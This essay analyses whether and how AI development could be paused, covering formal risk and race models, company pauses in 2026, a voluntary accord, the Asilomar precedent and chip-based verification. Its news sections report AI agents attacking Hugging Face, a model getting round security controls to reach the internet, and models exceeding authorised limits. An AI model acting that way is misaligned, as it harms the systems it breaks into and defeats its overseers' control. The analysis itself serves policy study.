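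He models an AI company that divides its growing computing power between customers, capability research and safety research. Safety knowledge lowers the danger of every later model. If the final model would be dangerous at a rate $h$ a month without protection, the ceiling is $\bar{c}$, and putting all computing power into safety lowers the danger at a rate $m$ a month, the company needs at least

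$$\frac{\ln(h/\bar{c})}{m}$$

months to meet the ceiling. No reordering of the work can avoid this.

Gan bases his example on the AI Futures Project's judgements. At full speed, AI takes 18 months to go from fully automating software engineering to beating top experts at almost every intellectual task, with a 75 per cent chance that people permanently lose control. The final model is about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, and the required safety work takes at least 17.2 months. If the company limits its delay to a year so that a rival cannot overtake it, it has 30 months in all. It can therefore keep its promises on both risk and delay only if safety research is at least $17.2/30$, or 57 per cent, as productive as Gan assumes.

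He also describes a policy that works if research is at least 69 per cent as productive as assumed. For a year, the company puts all its computing power into safety. Its computing power quadruples during that year, so it can then follow its original path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and put the rest into safety research. At 69 per cent productivity, this leaves an 8 per cent chance of catastrophe. Customers get nothing for two and a half years and lose 13 per cent of the value of five years of service. If research is known to be as productive as Gan assumes, a shorter version with seven and a half months of initial safety work also leaves an 8 per cent risk, and customers lose 4.1 per cent.

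If safety research achieves nothing, slowing down can increase the risk. In Gan's example, a rule that limits computing power for capability research raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the company spends longer operating dangerous models. Faster growth is safer in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's analysis for the same reason.

Gan's results bear on Bostrom's advice to hurry towards superintelligence and then pause. If early safety knowledge keeps its value, the best time to start a 12-month pause is at the beginning. If stronger models triple the productivity of safety research and half of the early knowledge is lost, the best time to start is about nine months in. But waiting until then lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 30 to 27 per cent, so most of the benefit comes from having the pause rather than from its exact timing.

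The ceiling can also sound stricter than it is. Gan's ceiling allows each of three companies a risk of catastrophe of about 1.6 per cent a month. If all three stayed at that limit for 30 months, the chance of catastrophe would be 77 per cent. A government that wanted to limit the total risk would do better to set a cap for the whole period.

All these figures come from judgements, not measurements, and many people think 75 per cent is far too high. Gan finds that safety research has to be just as productive when the starting risk is lower, provided the ceiling falls in proportion. He assumes that the company obeys, that outsiders can measure the danger each month, and that the rival does not change pace in response.

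### Why collapse does not fit

Extinction is easier to model mathematically because it leaves no survivors whose welfare an economist would have to estimate. Trammell and Aschenbrenner count only catastrophes that kill everyone or permanently reduce global welfare to about zero, so they exclude a civilisational collapse from which people rebuild.

At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1 per cent chance of a collapse that kills 30 per cent of people is worth $30,000 a person, before counting anything the survivors lose. The survivors' losses are much harder to include, because Jones's formula was designed to compare rich people with slightly richer ones and doesn't work for a fall as large as this one could be. Average consumption in the United States is about 50 times that of the least developed countries, where people live not much better than most people did through history. If survivors fell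 to that level, the formula with a $\gamma$ of 2 would put their welfare at $7-50=-43$, on a scale where death is 0 and life today is 6. Survival would then be far worse than extinction, although most people in history lived at that level and did not prefer to die. With a $\gamma$ of 1, the same lives score about 2.1, or a third of today's welfare.

The length of the collapse matters too. For people now alive, a two-century collapse might be almost as bad as extinction, since none of them would see the recovery. But if everyone who might ever live counts equally, extinction is far worse, because a long future could still follow a collapse. Leaving out future generations therefore understates how much worse extinction is than a recoverable collapse.

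In Jones's model, spending also helps only by making catastrophe less likely. Food stores, seed banks and spare parts for power grids would not change that probability, but they could keep many survivors alive and shorten the recovery. They have no value in a model where everyone dies. A calculation for collapse would need estimates of how many people would die, how poor the survivors would be, how long rebuilding would take and how likely the rebuilding would be to fail. It could justify spending on recovery even where a delay would do little good.

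The models' advice follows largely from what they assume about learning, reversibility and future people.

| Model | Learning | Reversibility | Future people | Which way it points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones on spending | None; money lowers the risk by an assumed amount | Extinction is final | Left out, except in one variant | Spend on safety, unless the risk is low or money does little |
| Jones on growth | None; the annual risk is known | People can stop using AI, but extinction is final | Counted, at a discount | Stop early if extra consumption loses value quickly, unless AI lengthens life |
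| Trammell and Aschenbrenner | None about the danger; technology and wealth bring protection | Catastrophe is final | Counted through the chance that catastrophe ever happens | Faster growth in general, up to a point |
| Acemoglu and Lensman | By waiting | Some damage is hard to undo | No separate weight | Adopt slowly at first |
| Koh and Sanguanmoo | By waiting and by using | Nobody can scale the technology back | No separate weight | A cap that moves with the evidence |
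| Gan | Safety research lowers the danger at an unknown rate | Loss of control is final | Left out | An early pause for safety work, if the research is productive enough |

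## Whether restraint would hold under competition

A developer that stops to make its AI safe may lose the lead to one that carries on. If this always happened, putting safety first would change who built the first dangerous system without making the system any safer. It might even make matters worse, since the most careful developers would be the first to drop out. The same objection applies to countries.

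### The race to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety competing developers would give up when $n$ teams race to build the first AI powerful enough to transform the world. Each team has a random capability $c$ between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is $c-s$, so every precaution slows it down. The team with the highest score builds the AI, which works safely with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster.

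A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at $1-e$, where $e$ measures enmity. When $e$ is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when $e$ is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The number $\mu$ measures how much ability matters compared with cutting corners. If $\mu$ is large, a weak team gains little by neglecting safety. If $\mu$ is close to zero, the teams are almost equally able and the least careful one wins.

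Suppose two teams compete, $\mu$ and $e$ are both 1, and neither team knows its own capability or the other's. If both choose the same level of safety $s$, each has an even chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by one percentage point raises its chance of winning by about one point. Winning gives it a chance $s$ of success and losing gives it nothing, so the gain is about $0.01s$. But the team would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases its AI is now one point more likely to cause a disaster, so the loss is $0.01\times0.5$. The gain and loss are equal when $s$ is 0.5.

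At that point neither team can do better by changing its own choice, which is what economists call a Nash equilibrium. The chance of disaster is 50 per cent. Each team has a 25 per cent chance of building a safe AI, and it would have a 50 per cent chance if both took every precaution. With $n$ teams the equilibrium is

$$s=\frac{\mu}{en}$$

whenever that is less than 1, so more teams and more enmity both reduce safety.

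If every team's capability is public, the stronger team always wins, but its lead limits how careful it can be. If it is ahead by 0.3 and chooses a safety level of 0.5, the weaker team can overtake it with a safety level just below 0.2, and would rather do that than lose. The leader is secure only at 0.3, where the weaker team could at best draw level by taking no precautions. The average lead between two such teams is one third, so the average chance of disaster is 67 per cent. This knowledge makes the race more dangerous, because two teams that can see they are close have to abandon almost all caution.

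The chances of disaster below follow from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues, with $\mu$ equal to 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Risk in the model is always lowest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. When enmity is lower, however, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than for each to know only its own. Adding teams can also reduce the risk, but only when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals. With $\mu$ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the risk falls from 3 per cent with two teams to 1.3 per cent with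 five.

Nobody has measured $\mu$ or $e$ for real companies, so these percentages are not forecasts. The model has one race with one winner, whereas companies release several AI systems a year and can lose one round without losing everything. It assumes that teams know exactly how dangerous their choices are, although real developers disagree about this. It also has no government, and a reader in the LessWrong discussion *ai arms race* suggested adding a regulator. The same reader pointed out that developers may need some kinds of safety for their systems to work well at all, which would weaken the assumption that every precaution slows development.

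### From February to August

Anthropic had promised since 2023 to pause development if it could not make its models safe enough. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy, and Semafor reported that month that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic set no date for restoring the promise, which had been its most demanding. OpenAI had made a similar change in April 2025, writing that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. Both companies were making their caution depend on their competitors, much as the leader in the race model can be only as careful as its lead allows.

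OpenAI nevertheless slowed down alone that summer, after its agents attacked Hugging Face. It stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it meant to release while it strengthened its research environments and expanded monitoring, according to EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate*. It announced the pause on 18 August and said its largest planned run was still on hold. It restarted that run ten days later and began releasing GPT-6 Astra to customers on 3 September, so the pause delayed the company by a few weeks at most.

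Anthropic did something similar at about the same time. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company suspended outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, and stopped its riskier kinds of reinforcement learning for several weeks. Most of that training had resumed by the start of September. Meta did not pause, judging by the PYMNTS headline *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*.

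OpenAI and Anthropic were each responding to break-ins by their own agents, rather than Anthropic following OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reports that some people in the industry credited the employees' July letter, which both companies had endorsed within hours. The break-ins are the simpler explanation, because both companies concentrated on the training and testing that had gone wrong.

### A September of promises and pauses

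In early September, Sam Altman discussed with his staff a voluntary pause coordinated with rival companies. Siddiqui (2026) noted in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that agreement might be difficult. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI companies all endorsed slower development within a nine-hour period on 12 September, the day of Amodei's first essay on pacing. Such agreement between rivals is unusual, but endorsing a slower pace requires no sacrifice until someone specifies how much slower it should be.

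Eight days later, one of OpenAI's models got round its security controls and reached the internet without permission. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. It set no end date, saying it would resume when it was confident in its extra safeguards. By late November it was writing about the pause in the past tense. The company says it paused "at a real competitive cost", but it has published no figure. It also complained that it was making such decisions without knowing whether other companies worked to comparable standards, which suggests it had no assurance that they would pause too.

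News broke on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* attributes the decision to concerns raised by OpenAI's own researchers. Reuters reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. Withholding a finished product indefinitely looks like a larger sacrifice than giving up two weeks of training. But customers may not want an agent that exceeds its instructions, so safety and commercial interest partly coincided in this case.

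### Anthropic's six weeks

Anthropic's delay of 30 November was different because no accident prompted it. The company put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November until January, and said it would wait longer if it was not satisfied by then. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety* that it moved more than 100 extra employees to safety work, including senior technical leaders, and built restricted computing clusters to make its models harder to steal. It also began its experiment of waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build better ones.

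A six-week delay is short compared with the year or two that Amodei hopes to gain for safety research, but it is a larger share of the gaps between competitors. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report, gives his estimate that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and that Chinese models are usually no more than six to twelve months behind. If Anthropic's lead were three months, two such delays would use it up. METR found that the company now improves its models about twice as fast as a year ago, so a six-week delay now forgoes roughly as much progress as a twelve-week delay did then.

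The company's shares closed 15.9 per cent higher that day. The rise is some evidence against the claim that shareholders would never tolerate restraint, though it does not show how a long pause would affect the share price.

OpenAI's essay, published the same day, agreed with much of Anthropic's argument but announced no matching delay. The company noted that it had published its perplexity scores even though they were commercially sensitive. In the race model, telling rivals how capable you are can make a friendlier race safer, but it makes a bitter one more dangerous or leaves it no safer. The model does not include how careful rivals are being, which is the information OpenAI says it lacks. In a stag hunt, where each side prefers to hold back if the other does, evidence of the other's caution could be enough to stop the race.

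Companies under heavy competition have therefore held back, usually for weeks and usually after something had gone wrong. None has yet kept holding back while a rival overtook it, which is the situation the objection is about.

### The Accord and the channel to Beijing

A government can remove the problem within its borders by binding every company at once. On 29 September, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Amodei says the accord recommends steps similar to his earlier proposal for embedded evaluators.

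The Accord brought in companies that had shown less interest in slowing down, and outside auditors could give each signatory some evidence about the others. But the Accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Trump called it "morally binding". A company that broke it would risk embarrassment, which is a weak deterrent if breaking it meant reaching superintelligence first.

Four days earlier, after a summit between Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, the United States had announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a continuing dialogue between the two governments. Such a channel could stop one side from mistaking an escaped AI system for a deliberate attack, but it does not limit what either country builds. Limits can come long after a channel is set up. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963 and first agreed to limit their missiles in 1972.

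### What voters want and what Congress can pass

The President opposes binding rules and any policy of pacing, but the public seems to disagree. According to 80,000 Hours, four in five Americans, including almost 80 per cent of Republicans, want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development. It also reports that 67 per cent think AI is advancing too quickly and 2 per cent too slowly. The four-in-five figure closely matches a 2025 Gallup survey that asked about rules for AI safety and data security together, so some respondents may have been thinking about their personal data. People who favour rules may also care more about prices or jobs when they vote.

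The midterm elections of November 2026 changed what Congress might do. Democrats will have at least 250 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. The number of votes needed to pass a bill depends on whether the President vetoes it.

| Task | Votes needed | Republicans needed if every Democrat agrees |
|---|---|---|
| Overcome a filibuster in the Senate | 60 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 11 |
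| Override a veto in the House | 290 | Up to 40 |

Several Republican senators, including Josh Hawley and Marsha Blackburn, have led efforts to regulate AI, so getting 60 votes may be possible. Overriding a veto would be much harder. 80,000 Hours, which wants strong rules, thinks a bill that could get enough votes today might be too weak to be useful.

Congress could also attach money for CAISI, the government's AI safety body, to a defence or spending bill that a president can hardly refuse to sign. Senators could question nominees for AI-related posts and hold up their appointments. Committees could make company staff testify under oath about how much computing power they are using and whether they have withheld embarrassing safety test results. None of this would slow training by itself, but testimony about rivals' precautions would supply some of the information that OpenAI says it lacks.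 California, where most of the leading American AI companies are based, could also act alone.

80,000 Hours expects that only another incident at least as shocking as the Hugging Face attack will change the President's mind or produce a majority that can override him. It therefore wants people to draft good laws now, before legislators have to act in anger and in a hurry. The companies' own pauses also came after an incident.

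### Asilomar, 1975

Scientists have held back a promising technology before. In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, and the biochemist Paul Berg planned to put genes from a virus that causes tumours in animals into bacteria that live in the human gut. Colleagues worried about what would happen if the bacteria escaped. In July 1974 Berg and ten others published a letter asking researchers everywhere to stop certain experiments until they understood the risks.

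Researchers largely complied. In February 1975 about 140 of them met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed on how to resume. Riskier experiments would require more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them, and the most dangerous experiments were ruled out for the time being. The US National Institutes of Health turned this agreement into rules in 1976, and relaxed them over the following years as experience suggested the work was safer than people had feared.

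The scientists paused before anyone was hurt, then resumed under conditions that changed with the evidence, which is close to what supporters of pacing want for AI. The halt on most experiments lasted about seven months, longer than any delay AI companies announced in 2026, and it didn't become the permanent ban that critics of pauses fear.

Competition was much weaker, though. Fairly few university laboratories could do the work, most depended on public money that the government could withdraw, and the biotechnology industry hardly existed. A biologist who waited might lose a prize or a publication, whereas an AI company might lose a market worth hundreds of billions of dollars. In the race model's terms, enmity was low and skipping precautions brought little advantage. Biologists could also seal an experiment in a room, and nobody is sure how to build an equivalent for a very capable AI.

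The precedent is least encouraging between states. Soviet scientists attended Asilomar, but at about that time their government was building up a huge secret biological weapons programme that used the new genetics. The Soviet Union had signed the 1972 treaty banning such weapons, which provided for no routine inspections. Bill Joy's example of successful relinquishment is the American decision to give up biological weapons, but the Soviet Union secretly made more of them after that decision.

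### Progress that piles up during a pause

Even a pause that everyone observed could end in the sudden jump that Bostrom warns about, as developers used the chips and ideas that had accumulated during it. Carlsmith shares this worry and calls the stored progress an "overhang".

The size of the jump depends on the length of the pause. Suppose that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given result every eight months, the rate Carlsmith cites, and that the world's stock of AI chips doubles every year. After a two-year pause, developers would have 8 times the efficiency and 4 times the chips, so their next model could use 32 times as much effective computing power as their last. Without the pause, the same growth would have come in smaller steps, and people could have studied each new model before building the next. After a six-week delay, the increase would be only about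 22 per cent, so the objection is weak against anything a company did in 2026.

A longer pause needs a plan for how it ends. If a rule let developers no more than double their effective computing power at each step, and required three months of testing after each one, the 32-fold increase would take five steps and 15 months. Governments could also limit chip production during the pause, or require companies to spend some of their growing computing power on safety. Li Gan's proposed year of safety work depends on such a plan, because the company's computing power quadruples while it waits. Accumulated chips are dangerous only if developers can put them all into capability on the day the pause ends, which is when rivals would most want to do so. The rule for restarting would therefore have to be in force before the pause began.

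Existing models could stay in use during a pause on training. Hospitals could continue to secure their software with them, and schools and courts could get used to them, so society might be better prepared for the next model than if it had arrived sooner.

### Could anyone check?

A government that suspects its rival of cheating will probably cheat too. Inspectors can watch the mines, factories and reactors that produce material for nuclear weapons. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI has no comparable bottleneck. Carlsmith thinks computing power is one for now, because frontier AI depends on large numbers of chips from a very specific supply chain. A few companies make nearly all of the most advanced chips, and a data centre that uses as much electricity as a city is hard to hide.

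Inspectors who count a company's chips still need to find out what the chips are used for. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to do this without the company handing over all its secrets. Each chip would occasionally store a record of the model it was training. The company would keep a log of the whole training run, and inspectors would check that the records matched the log.

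The inspectors would need to examine surprisingly few chips. If a forbidden training run used a fraction $f$ of a country's declared chips, the chance that $k$ chips chosen at random would all miss it is

$$(1-f)^k.$$

Under Shavit's scheme, inspectors who checked a sample of 300 of a country's declared chips would miss a training run that used 1 per cent of them only about 5 per cent of the time. But the method fails if the country has undeclared chips. Inspectors would then have to track chips from the factory onwards, and smugglers already move them past American export controls. The scheme also requires changes to hardware or its software that nobody has yet made on a large scale.

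Algorithms remain harder to check than chips, and each improvement in them increases what hidden chips can do. A country could also get around an agreement by stealing models instead of training its own. 80,000 Hours considers it entirely possible that the Chinese government is stealing models from American companies. Anthropic's new computing clusters therefore matter for any treaty as well as for its own business.

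People who disagree about whether a halt can be verified often have halts of different lengths in mind. At the rate of algorithmic progress that Carlsmith cites, a country that hid a tenth of the frontier's computing power would catch up in a little over two years. Inspections that missed this much computing power could therefore support a halt of one year, and perhaps two, but not ten.
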